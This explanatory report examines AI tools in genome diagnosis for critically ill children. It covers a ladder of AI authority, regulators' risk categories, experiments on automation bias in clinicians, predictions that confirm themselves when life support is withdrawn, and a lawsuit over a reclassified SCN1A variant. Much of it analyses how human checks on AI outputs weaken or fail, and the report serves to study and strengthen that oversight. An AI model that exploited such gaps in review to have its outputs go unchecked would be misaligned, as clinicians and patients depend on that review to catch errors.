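The levels below differ in what a person has to do to stop an output from taking effect. The examples are invented.

| Level | What the output does | Example | What a person must do to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists candidates | A ranker shows the geneticist *KCNQ2* and four other genes | Choose another gene, or none |
| 2 | Recommends one | A language model proposes *KCNQ2* epilepsy and gives reasons | Decline to accept it |
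| 3 | Stands unless someone objects | The laboratory's system releases the AI's classification at 6 p.m. unless a geneticist stops it | Notice the problem and object in time |
| 4 | Triggers an action at once | A finding of cobalamin C deficiency places an order for vitamin B12 | Reverse the action afterwards |
| 5 | Closes an option without review | A result of "no treatable cause" cancels further metabolic tests | Find out that the option existed, and reopen it |

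Exomiser in Rotterdam and o3 in Boston worked at the first two levels, at least for the candidates they put forward, because people reviewed those candidates before anyone acted on them. The step from level 2 to level 3 is bigger than it looks, because a level 3 report goes out even if the geneticist is off sick, while a level 2 report waits.

Level 5 is above level 4 because nobody sees a test that a computer cancelled, whereas a nurse who sees an unexpected vitamin order can ask about it. But the ladder ranks authority, not danger. An automatic vitamin dose will usually do less harm than a level 2 recommendation that persuades a family to end life support.

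### How device regulators sort the same software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, sorts medical software differently. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the significance of the software's output for the decision:

- Software "informs" if its output will not trigger any immediate or near-term action.
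- It "drives" clinical management if the output guides the next tests or treatments, for example as an aid to a definitive diagnosis.
- It "treats or diagnoses" if users will act on the output immediately or soon.

The result is a category from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

| Condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
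| Non-serious | II | I | I |

AI for children in intensive care belongs in the top row. IMDRF calls a condition critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. Its definition also mentions fragile populations, such as children, and diseases that progress so fast that the user may not be able to reflect on the output. One category IV example is software that analyses spinal fluid to tell two kinds of meningitis apart in children.

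A ranker that helps a geneticist reach a diagnosis seems to fit "drive", which would put it in category III. A manufacturer might argue for category II by describing the ranked list as only background information. An AI result that triggers a drug order is clearly in category IV.

The category depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose for the software, whereas the ladder describes how a hospital uses it. The same program may be in category III both at a laboratory where a geneticist approves each result and at one that releases results unless somebody objects. IMDRF lists the user's reliance on the output and ability to detect errors among the things that affect patient safety, but neither is a separate factor in the grid. IMDRF also states that the scheme is not a regulatory classification, and legal tests for automated decisions have their own criteria.

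A supplement, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), matches the ladder more closely because it adds degrees of autonomy. Non-autonomous software helps a user decide, as at levels 1 and 2. Supervised software affects care without anyone's approval, but a user can intervene, which is roughly level 3. Autonomous software affects the next step with no user involved, as at levels 4 and 5.

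"Conditionally autonomous" software falls between the last two. It acts alone only on some results, such as a program that filters out normal findings and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. Variant filters do nearly the same. A laboratory may truthfully say that an expert reviews every candidate, even though the software has already discarded millions of variants that no expert will see.

### How advice comes to decide

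Some filtering is unavoidable because nobody can read every variant. Whether a filter's output is advice or a decision depends on whether anyone can recover the variants it discards. In Rotterdam, Exomiser's ranking was advice about the variants placed high enough for review and close to a decision about the rest, including the causative *SAMD9* variant. The referring geneticist could override the ranking by requesting any gene, but this works only if the geneticist already suspects that gene.

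Software can have a similar effect before there are any variants to interpret. Pediatrics Nationwide's *Genomics Testing in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (2025) cites a paper on NeoGx, software that recommends newborns for rapid genome sequencing. A doctor can easily refuse such a recommendation. But if doctors came to treat the lack of one as a reason not to test, a child with an unusual illness might never be sequenced.

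Uncertainty can also be lost before a result reaches the intensive care doctor. Laboratories have good reasons to leave computer scores out of their reports, but without them the doctor can't tell whether the AI ranked *KCNQ2* far ahead of every other gene or barely ahead of one with a much better prognosis. The geneticist may have seen that the ranking was close and still signed a report that names one gene. A plain sentence naming the second-ranked gene and the test that would distinguish between the two would give the doctor a basis for questioning the result.

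Rules that link treatment to genotype give the classification authority over people who may disagree with it. Suppose a hospital offers an experimental drug only to children with a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in a certain gene. A child whose variant gets 4 points from an AI predictor would qualify if her laboratory added 2 points for rarity, but not if it added 1. Her illness is the same either way, and everyone involved has followed the rules without deciding what is best for her.

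Hospitals often have good reason to keep rules that make treatment depend on how a variant is classified. KJ Muldoon's gene editor was designed for one variant and would have been useless to a child without that variant. A hospital can keep such a rule and name someone who may reopen the classification when it conflicts with the child's condition, for example by ordering a test of the enzyme that the gene encodes.

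A deadline can have the same effect as a rule. In Rotterdam, doctors had only the provisional answer for about 13 days on average. If a family has agreed to decide about the ventilator within that time, the provisional answer may settle the matter before anyone has confirmed it. Postponing the decision can mean two more weeks of intensive care for a child who may be in pain, so it will sometimes be better to ask the laboratory to confirm the one variant that the decision depends on before any others.

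### Is anyone there to question the result?

All these remedies require somebody who understands genetics. *How Neonatologists Use Genetic Testing* (Callahan, Flibotte and colleagues, 2021) surveyed American neonatologists about who talks to families. Neonatologists discuss the test with parents beforehand in 81% of responses, and the genetics team does in 58%. Almost all neonatologists disclose the result themselves, but geneticists also do so in 81% of responses and genetic counsellors in 61%. Because the answers overlap, many families hear from both the neonatologist and a genetics specialist.

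A smaller survey, *Perspectives of United States neonatologists on genetic testing practices* (2022), received answers from 162 neonatologists at 112 intensive care units. Genetic consultations were available at 78% of the units. More than 30% lacked routine access to exome or genome sequencing, according to *Quality improvement initiative to optimize use of rapid genomic sequencing*, which cites the same survey.

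Even the most specialised hospitals can have this problem. *Provision and availability of genomic medicine services* reports on 32 American level IV units, which treat the sickest newborns. Rapid exome or genome sequencing was available in 22 of them (69%), but only 13 (41%) could get a genetics consultation the same day. At least 9 units therefore had rapid sequencing without same-day consultation, and could receive a result on a day when no geneticist was available to discuss it.

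Mowery and Brunelli cite a more reassuring figure, that 91% of level IV units involve a geneticist or genetic counsellor in counselling after a result. Both figures can be right if the specialist usually comes, but often not on the same day. That delay hardly matters for a decision about a drug to prevent seizures next month, but if the decision is about a ventilator tonight, the neonatologist may be the only person who can question the report.

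Hospitals seem to control the ordering of genetic tests better than the interpretation of results. Of the 32 units, 26 restricted access to exome or genome sequencing, most often by requiring a specialist's approval. This may prevent unnecessary tests, but it doesn't help a doctor who has to interpret a result at the weekend.

In *View of healthcare professionals on ultra-rapid genome sequencing*, 91% of 116 respondents thought a clinical geneticist and the intensive care doctor should ideally give the family the result together, but only 59% thought this feasible. Almost all (95%) wanted the family to hear the result before doctors start a treatment based on it. An AI system at level 4 would go against this preference unless it was designed to pause until the family had been told.

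*Education and Training of Non-Genetics Providers* says that there are too few genetics specialists and that other clinicians, often with limited training, increasingly order and interpret genetic tests. Courses may help. Mowery and Brunelli describe one for 26 physicians and 7 nurse practitioners, who afterwards felt more confident about using sequencing results. But clinicians could become more confident without getting better at spotting a wrong result, and that confidence could even make them less likely to phone a geneticist.

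None of these surveys asked about AI. They cover newborn units in the United States, except the survey on ultra-rapid sequencing, which also concerns older children. The figures from the 32 units are a few years old. Pediatrics Nationwide reports plans to repeat that survey after a symposium in November 2025.

### The doctor who has never overridden the AI

Suppose a hospital's rules let the geneticist reject any AI classification, but in 100 cases she never has. The hospital might say that the AI is advisory because she could have rejected any of them, while a critic might say that she approves the AI's classifications without scrutinizing them.

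Her record is some evidence, but it can't settle this alone. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and the errors are independent, the chance of 100 correct answers in a row is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If she has accepted all 100, she has almost certainly let at least one error through. After 20 cases, the chance of a perfect run is 36%, so a lack of overrides would mean little. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, even 100 correct answers in a row have a 37% chance. A hospital that doesn't know the AI's error rate for its own patients can't tell whether her record is suspicious.

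An AI output is advice if the clinician would have rejected it had the other evidence pointed against it. The files may contain traces of this, such as a report she delayed, an extra blood test from the father, or a call to the neurologist about a sign that didn't fit. If she had the raw evidence and an hour to study it, and she checked and agreed, the AI was advising her. If she had ten minutes and a gene name, the output decided the treatment or care, whatever the rules were. Quotas for overrides would be a bad solution because she could meet them by rejecting correct answers. Experiments in which researchers plant wrong AI answers test more directly whether a clinician in her position would reject one.

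### The negative result that ends the search

Suppose the AI finds nothing in the genome of the girl with seizures. Formally, this is the weakest possible output, a level 1 list with no entries. Her doctors conclude that she has no treatable genetic disease, cancel the remaining metabolic tests and start to discuss comfort care. The effect is the same as at level 5, even though nobody has written a rule that a negative result ends the search or remembers deciding to end it.

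Negative results are also harder to check than positive ones. If a report identifies a *KCNQ2* variant, the laboratory can confirm it by another method, test the parents and compare the associated disease with the girl's signs. After a negative report, the laboratory can only check the search itself, and a busy doctor will rarely ask for that, even though the child may still have a genetic disease.

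Negative results should still have some influence. *Quality improvement initiative to optimize use of rapid genomic sequencing* lists treatment and goals of care among the things a non-diagnostic result can inform. When the Californian baby's parents chose comfort care after a negative result, the result influenced the decision heavily, but it was still advisory because the team had checked it against the question the parents cared about.

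Doctors can also rely less on the genome in their search. Before the result arrives, they can list the treatable diseases they would pursue anyway and look for them in other ways. For instance, some causes of newborn seizures respond to vitamin B6, so a doctor can give the vitamin and see whether it helps. The girl will then have had the treatment even if the AI doesn't report one of those causes.

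### A system that shows what colleagues would do

Genome AI influences decisions about life support indirectly, through a diagnosis, but a Dutch system addresses the decision itself. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals developed the system with Councyl, a company in Delft. Four of the paper's authors own, co-founded or work for Councyl.

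The team gave 36 intensive care specialists and trainees 25 hypothetical patients each. For each patient, the doctors chose between continuing life support, continuing it for a one-week trial, and withdrawing it. A statistical model then estimated how much weight they gave to 12 factors, including age, frailty, suffering, expected disability, and the wishes of the patient or family. When a doctor enters these factors for a new patient, the system shows the percentage of colleagues who would probably make each choice, and colours show which choice each factor favours. In the paper's example, the system estimated that 9% would continue life support.

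The weights are easy to read. With everything else equal, each additional 15 years of age divided the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing by about 6 (*e*^1.85). If the patient or family would most likely find the expected disabilities unacceptable, the odds fell by a factor of about 27. This is an advantage over many AI systems, because a doctor can see why the percentage is low and disagree with a particular weight.

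None of this applies to critically ill children. The hypothetical patients were 40, 55, 70 or 85 years old, and none had a named disease. Frailty before admission also has no obvious meaning for a baby who has never left hospital.

The system formally only advises. Thoral and colleagues chose to show percentages instead of a recommendation, partly because they worry that the tool may reinforce majority opinion. A trainee who wants to continue treatment and sees "9%" may still find it hard to say so in a meeting. The figure comes from a formula, although it looks like a vote, and none of the 36 doctors has seen the patient. The majority opinion among doctors may also differ from the public's. Thoral and colleagues report that in similar experiments, members of the public chose withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses did.

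A blood test or an experiment can show that a variant was classified wrongly. The Dutch system predicts only what colleagues would choose, so no test of the patient can show that it is wrong, even though those colleagues may all be mistaken.

A version for children is feasible, since researchers have already used the same method for decisions about surgery in newborns with necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. If the hypothetical cases included genetic results, the model would also record how doctors react to them. A model built on the answers from the American vignette experiment would count a VUS in favour of withdrawing treatment, and would present that weighting to the next doctor as the judgement of experienced colleagues.

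## Would doctors catch a wrong AI result?

Another test can expose a wrong variant classification, but only if somebody doubts the result enough to order one. The test may save the child if it is ordered before a decision about life support, but after that it can only correct the record.

Doctors may not question AI results often enough because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since measured it in doctors by deliberately giving them wrong advice. None of the experiments below used genome reports or took place in a children's intensive care unit, so applying their findings to either is an extrapolation.

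### What wrong advice does to doctors

The classic example is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. But the product was fictitious, and a hospital would probably not buy one that was wrong in 30% of cases.

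A larger and more recent experiment found a smaller effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine American states to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe, using cases from real records. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease, or none of them, and each disease had its own treatment.

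The clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with an AI model that scored the likelihood of each disease. In three of the six, the model was wrong about at least one disease. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the scores. For the others, the software hid some scores, nearly all of them wrong, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the scores that the software would hide.

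| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Wrong score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points. They were right only 62% of the time without it, so these were hard decisions, and genome sequencing is also used for hard cases.

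These clinicians never learned what happened to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors that information, and most of them still followed the AI. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors saw 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

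The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

Part of the explanation is that the doctors' own choices made the label look right. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so at those rates about 19 of those 30 would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. To detect the error, the doctors had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

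But arithmetic can't explain the results of the second experiment, in which the drug did nothing and 70% of patients in both groups recovered whether or not they received it. The 118 doctors still gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

The setting was very artificial. The participants had signed up to an online survey platform as doctors, and they saw only the label and the outcome for each patient, whereas a doctor at a bedside has the child's history, an examination and colleagues to ask. Nobody told the participants whether the AI had been tested, so they may reasonably have assumed that it had. In the first experiment, doctors who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than the others did,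 so a hospital's survey of staff trust in AI may not identify the people most likely to be misled.

### Experience, time pressure and explanations

Experience protects doctors to some extent. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 10 points and that of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter, by 18 points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a more encouraging study by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

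An intensive care doctor with 20 years' experience may never have seen a child with the disease that a genome report names. She also can't look at the variant and compare it with others she has seen, as she could with a rash. In judging whether a *KCNQ2* variant is pathogenic, she may be closer to the medical students than to the experienced doctors.

Parents resemble the laypeople in the study even more closely. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a wrong AI answer reduced laypeople's accuracy by 14.6%, and a wrong answer with a fluent explanation reduced it by 21.1%. Parents who put their daughter's report into a chatbot could come to the meeting about her ventilator convinced of something false.

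Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how time pressure affects pathology experts' use of AI estimates. Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. Half of the images had a time limit. The rate at which experts abandoned a correct judgement after seeing a wrong AI estimate was about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

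Researchers often measure such influence with the "weight of advice":

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and she settles on 50%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, which gives it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and more under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less. Intensive care teams usually have hours or days, not seconds, so only the direction of these results is likely to carry over.

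A diagnosis can't be averaged in this way, because the girl with seizures either has the *KCNQ2* disease or doesn't. So it should matter more whether the doctor can follow the AI's reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI, while the other two formats brought no clear improvement.

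When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 25% to 31% of cases if they had seen a single diagnosis, in 30% if they had seen the reasoning, and in 63% to 80% if they had seen that answer first in a ranked list. Tools such as GEM and DeepRare also produce ranked lists. But GPT-4 was wrong about 7 of the 20 cases in the list format and 4 with step-by-step reasoning, so the groups did not get wrong advice about the same set of patients. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without advice.

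Another experiment found no benefit from showing doctors the AI's reasoning. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 doctors five cases each of rare blood diseases. The doctors diagnosed each case alone, then after seeing the AI's ten suggestions, and again after reading its reasoning. The suggestions helped the less experienced doctors enough that their results no longer differed clearly from the specialists'. But when the right disease was missing from the list, doctors mostly failed to improve or did worse, and reading the reasoning didn't help.

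Yu and colleagues estimated that the odds of no improvement were about 46 times higher after a wrong list, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to almost 5,900. It also combines doctors whom the list misled with doctors whom it merely failed to help, so it is weak evidence of how often a wrong answer replaces a right one.

### From X-rays to genomes

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check. A variant classification is among the hardest outputs for a bedside doctor to check, because it requires the sequencing data, the population databases, the parents' results and the training to weigh them. Vinas told a reporter that people find it especially difficult to learn from poor and uncertain evidence, which is what rare diseases offer,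 and concluded that AI errors might be even harder to detect there (Spichak, 2026, *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*).

The bedside doctor can judge better than the laboratory whether the disease fits the child. But a ranking program selects variants partly because they fit the signs in the child's record, so a wrong answer near the top of the list usually fits the recorded signs too. The doctor will catch the error mainly by knowing something nobody recorded, such as that the girl's seizures stop when she is warm and fed, or by noticing that an expected sign of the disease never appears.

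The geneticist and the laboratory specialists are better placed to catch an error, and they usually see the result first. A team has more chances to notice a mistake than the lone participants in these experiments, but each member may assume that someone else has checked. The bedside doctor in particular may believe that experts have already scrutinized a signed report, even when the person who signed it spent only ten minutes reviewing a ranked list.

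Real errors are probably rarer, too. The experimenters made the AI wrong in a large share of cases because they needed enough errors to study. A doctor who sees one wrong result in 50 has less reason to distrust the AI and may be less alert to that error. This evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate, but bedside doctors would probably miss a substantial share of wrong genome results if nobody with genetic training had questioned them first.

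### When doctors reject good advice

Doctors also sometimes distrust correct AI answers. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared doctors' reactions to OpenAI's o3 with and without tools whose use the doctors could follow. Doctors distrusted 52.9% of its correct answers without the tools and 4.6% with them. They trusted 27.4% of its wrong answers without the tools and 23.9% with them. The doctors were ranking several outputs, and the researchers counted anything below first place as distrust, so "distrust" sometimes meant only that a doctor preferred another answer.

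Specialists at Boston Children's Hospital nearly made this mistake when interpreting a genome. Spichak reports that the OpenAI model seemed to get one case wrong in an early test on 20 solved cases. "When we looked at the one that it got wrong," said Catherine Brownstein, who helped lead the work, "we were wrong." The model had found a second diagnosis that the clinicians had missed.

Larger trials also suggest that doctors fail to use good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' performance whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

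A human check can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor catches 7 of its 10 errors but also rejects 9 of its 90 correct answers. She ends up with 12 wrong decisions, compared with 10 if she had accepted every answer. She may still have done better for the children, because if she wrongly accepts a fatal diagnosis, a child who could have lived may die. Wrongly rejecting a diagnosis usually leads to another test or a delay, which is serious mainly when the disease needs urgent treatment.

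Doctors may also know something that an algorithm doesn't. Lantos considers this question for newborn intensive care in *What Do Clinical Intuitions of Non-Survival Add to the Predictive Power*, and the short answer in the subtitle is "It Depends on When You Ask." One plausible reason is that doctors and algorithms start with much the same measurements, but after a week the doctors have also watched the baby respond to treatment. A child's genome stays the same while she is in hospital, so bedside observations should gradually count for more in predicting her course.

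### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The easiest remedy is for doctors to write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI reports that people in the skin study deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first, even the doctors who otherwise resisted bad advice. For the girl with seizures, the neurologist could list the most likely diagnoses and the expected outlook before opening the genome report. The neurologist might still change a correct view after reading it, but the team would be able to see the change and ask why.

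A second reading also has some support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, describes a trial in which 72 doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, and it measured the quality of reasoning, not the number of errors caught. All the doctors had training in AI, so training alone had evidently left room for improvement.

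A second reader helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two readers each miss 20% of wrong results independently, both will miss only 4%. If both rely on the same false ClinVar entry, the figure could be close to 20%. A second ranking program that starts from the same list of variants can't find one that an earlier step discarded. A geneticist who starts from the sequencing data and the child's signs, without seeing the AI's answer, is a better check but takes longer and costs more.

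Experiments give only indirect support for showing doctors the evidence against an AI result. Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped, but Yu and colleagues found no further benefit from it. In both studies, the AI mostly explained why its answer was right. A list of alternatives also doesn't show what would make the first answer wrong. A report could state this directly, for example by noting that a *KCNQ2* diagnosis would be doubtful if the father were healthy and carried the same variant.

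Hiding doubtful answers can lead doctors to miss needed treatments. When the software in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment withheld its wrong scores, clinicians gave fewer unneeded treatments but still missed 42% of the needed ones, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Some may have read a missing score as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. In intensive care, a doctor could similarly read a blank space in a genome report as "no treatable disease".

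Warnings may also help. In three experiments with medical scenarios, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that participants who were warned picked up less of an AI's bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and accountability. These findings don't establish which remedy would work best for genome reports. An independent first judgement is the easiest to justify, because it takes only a few minutes and leaves a record even if it fails.

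### When death seems to confirm the prediction

An error that all these checks miss may become impossible to detect after the decision. If doctors end a child's life support because they predict she will die, her death will make the prediction look correct.

Suppose an AI flags 100 children as likely to die, and 80 of them would die even with full treatment. Doctors withdraw life support from 90 of the 100, chosen at random, and all 90 die. Of the 10 who remain on life support, 8 die. The hospital counts 98 deaths among the 100 flagged children and concludes that the AI was right 98% of the time. But 18 of the 90 children taken off life support would have survived with full treatment.

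In general, if *w* is the share of flagged children whose life support ends and *q* is the share who would die anyway, then

observed death rate = *w* + (1 − *w*) × *q*

With *w* fixed at 90%, the observed rate barely depends on whether the prediction was any good:

| Would die with full treatment | Observed deaths per 100 | Would have survived, among the 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98 | 18 |
| 50% | 95 | 45 |
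| 20% | 92 | 72 |

In the last row, the AI is wrong about four children in five and still looks 92% right.

Computer scientists call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. If the AI gave each of the 100 children an 80% risk of death, it was perfectly calibrated before anyone acted on its predictions. Afterwards 98% die, so the 80% estimate looks too low. If a developer retrains the AI on the new data, it will tell the next families the risk is 98%, because earlier families acted on the 80% estimate. For the same mix of patients, the AI can stay calibrated only if acting on its predictions doesn't change the death rate at each level of risk. Good calibration after the hospital starts using an AI therefore can't show that its predictions improved survival.

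Doctors can check the AI's predictions directly only against children who stay on life support. In the example, 8 of 10 such children die, which matches the true rate of 80%, but a sample that small is compatible with any rate from about 44% to 97%. Doctors also tend to end life support for the sickest children first, so those who continue are probably less ill, and their survival will make the AI look more pessimistic than it was. Children whose parents refuse withdrawal on religious grounds might provide a fairer comparison, because the parents' religion has little to do with how ill the child is.

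The problem could be large because many deaths in newborn intensive care follow a decision about treatment. Barry, Prentice and Wilkinson (2022), in *End‐of‐life care over four decades in a quaternary neonatal intensive care unit*, reviewed 88 deaths at a specialised unit in Melbourne between 2017 and 2020. In 80 cases (91%), doctors had withdrawn or limited life support. The comparable figure was 81% in a Canadian study and between 38% and 72% in older European and American ones. Units for older children may differ.

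Barry and colleagues took the prognoses of the 80 Melbourne infants from the treating doctors' notes. According to those notes, 61 would almost certainly have died anyway, the other 19 might have lived or died, and none would almost certainly have survived. If a doctor was wrongly certain that an infant would die, the review would count that infant among the 61. Because the review covers only deaths, it also leaves out any infant who went home after the parents refused withdrawal of treatment.

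Post-mortem examinations can reveal some errors, for instance if the organs don't show the damage the diagnosed disease should have caused. The Melbourne unit performed them after 58% of deaths in the mid-1980s but only 30% in the recent period. These cases provide little evidence about genomics, because rapid sequencing was often unavailable and doctors had usually decided on clinical grounds before a genetic result arrived.

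### When a variant changes class later

A child's death removes the best evidence about her prognosis, but her variant stays on record and a laboratory can reclassify it. When laboratories reclassify a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), they usually move it towards benign, but this doesn't show how often they reclassify these variants.

The reclassification rate understates the error rate, because laboratories can only change variants that somebody re-examines. Suppose a laboratory has reported 100 likely pathogenic variants, each with 90% certainty, so about 10 are harmless. If it re-examines 20 at random, it will find about 2 of the errors and report a reclassification rate of 2%. The families affected by the other 8 errors will hear nothing. Laboratories may also have less reason to re-examine a variant after the child has died, since no doctor is asking about her treatment.

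### The boy with an *SCN1A* variant

A South Carolina lawsuit that did not involve AI shows how late a new classification can arrive. The case is usually known as *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics*, after Amy Williams, the mother who brought it. The U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina's *Belser v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc* (2020) sets out the facts. Her son began having seizures at about four months old. In August 2006, his neurologist thought his history fitted Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that variants in the sodium-channel gene *SCN1A* can cause.

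That December, the boy started taking carbamazepine, a sodium channel blocker that doctors are not supposed to use in Dravet syndrome. The neurologist considered it the best option because two other drugs had failed and the diagnosis was uncertain. Sodium channel blockers can help children with *KCNQ2* epilepsy, so an AI that confused the two diseases could lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment.

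A geneticist in Atlanta ordered an *SCN1A* test and, in the meantime, made a preliminary diagnosis of a mitochondrial disease, which affects how cells produce energy. In June 2007, the laboratory, Athena Diagnostics, reported an *SCN1A* variant to the geneticist as a VUS. The geneticist later could not remember reviewing the report, and the neurologist said he never saw it. He continued the boy's carbamazepine at increasing doses, and the boy died in January 2008 after a seizure.

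According to The DNA Exchange's *What A Mess* (2020), a genetic counsellor's account of the case, Athena reclassified the variant as pathogenic in April 2009, 15 months after the death. Williams learned of the result only in September 2014, when she sought genetic testing before a possible second pregnancy. She received a revised report in 2015 and sued in 2016.

Williams alleged that research available in 2006 should have led Athena to call the variant pathogenic in 2007, and that this would have changed her son's treatment. Her medical expert testified that without carbamazepine, the boy would more likely than not have avoided the fatal seizure. The court did not accept that the laboratory had caused the death, because it found no evidence that the neurologist had received the report and considered the rest of the argument too speculative for a jury. It also held that the record did not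 support her claim that Athena misclassified the variant, and ruled for the companies without a full trial.

The court did not decide whether carbamazepine killed the boy. The DNA Exchange considers it the likely cause, but that is the writer's opinion. The same account notes that Athena cited no new evidence when it reclassified the variant, although most specialists who commented thought "uncertain" was an appropriate classification in 2007.

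Even if the classification was correct by the standards of the time, the report could have prompted a useful conversation. A VUS in *SCN1A* was not enough to diagnose Dravet syndrome, but the boy's neurologist already suspected the disease, so the result was a good reason to investigate further and reconsider the drug. The neurologist had written down his suspicion ten months before the laboratory issued its report, and there is no evidence that anyone compared the two.

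## Should an AI output ever settle the decision?

Software with the authority to withhold carbamazepine until someone compared the laboratory's report with the neurologist's notes might have helped the South Carolina boy. But if software had that much authority over a ventilator, a wrong result could lead to a child's death.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) borrows a definition of authority from the philosopher Arnon Keren. When an authority on a subject tells us something, we take it as a reason to disregard our other evidence, rather than just adding it to that evidence. By this definition, an AI output settles the decision about the girl's ventilator if her doctors and parents stop weighing her signs, her other tests and their own hopes for her once they have the output.

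### Speed, scarcity and doctors' mistakes

One argument for giving AI this authority is that delay causes deaths. Some treatable diseases do permanent damage within days, specialists take time to arrive, and the AI is usually right, so doctors should act on its output at once. *Genomic intensive care* (Wilkinson, Barnett and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of how a fast result can guide treatment, though it doesn't discuss AI authority. Variants in the gene *STXBP1* can cause a severe newborn epilepsy that may respond to folinic acid, a form of a B vitamin. In an infant with persistently low blood sugar, sequencing found the cause, the surgeons changed their planned operation, and the symptoms went away.

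The argument is convincing for folinic acid because an unnecessary dose does little harm. It is much weaker for ending life support, because a child on a ventilator will usually survive until a geneticist can review the result the next day, although she may suffer in the meantime.

Genetic results also lead doctors to limit treatment at least as often as to escalate it. Sen, Harmon and Gropman (2021), in *Select Ethical Aspects of Next-Generation Sequencing Tests for Newborn Screening*, list five studies of critically ill infants and children that counted both. Together, the studies tested 579 children and diagnosed 200. Doctors escalated care for 32 children and limited it for 40. Limiting care includes decisions other than ending life support, such as deferring a heart transplant because of a poor neurological outlook, so the 40 are not a count of deaths. Considering only the children who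 get a drug sooner still leaves out at least half of the effect.

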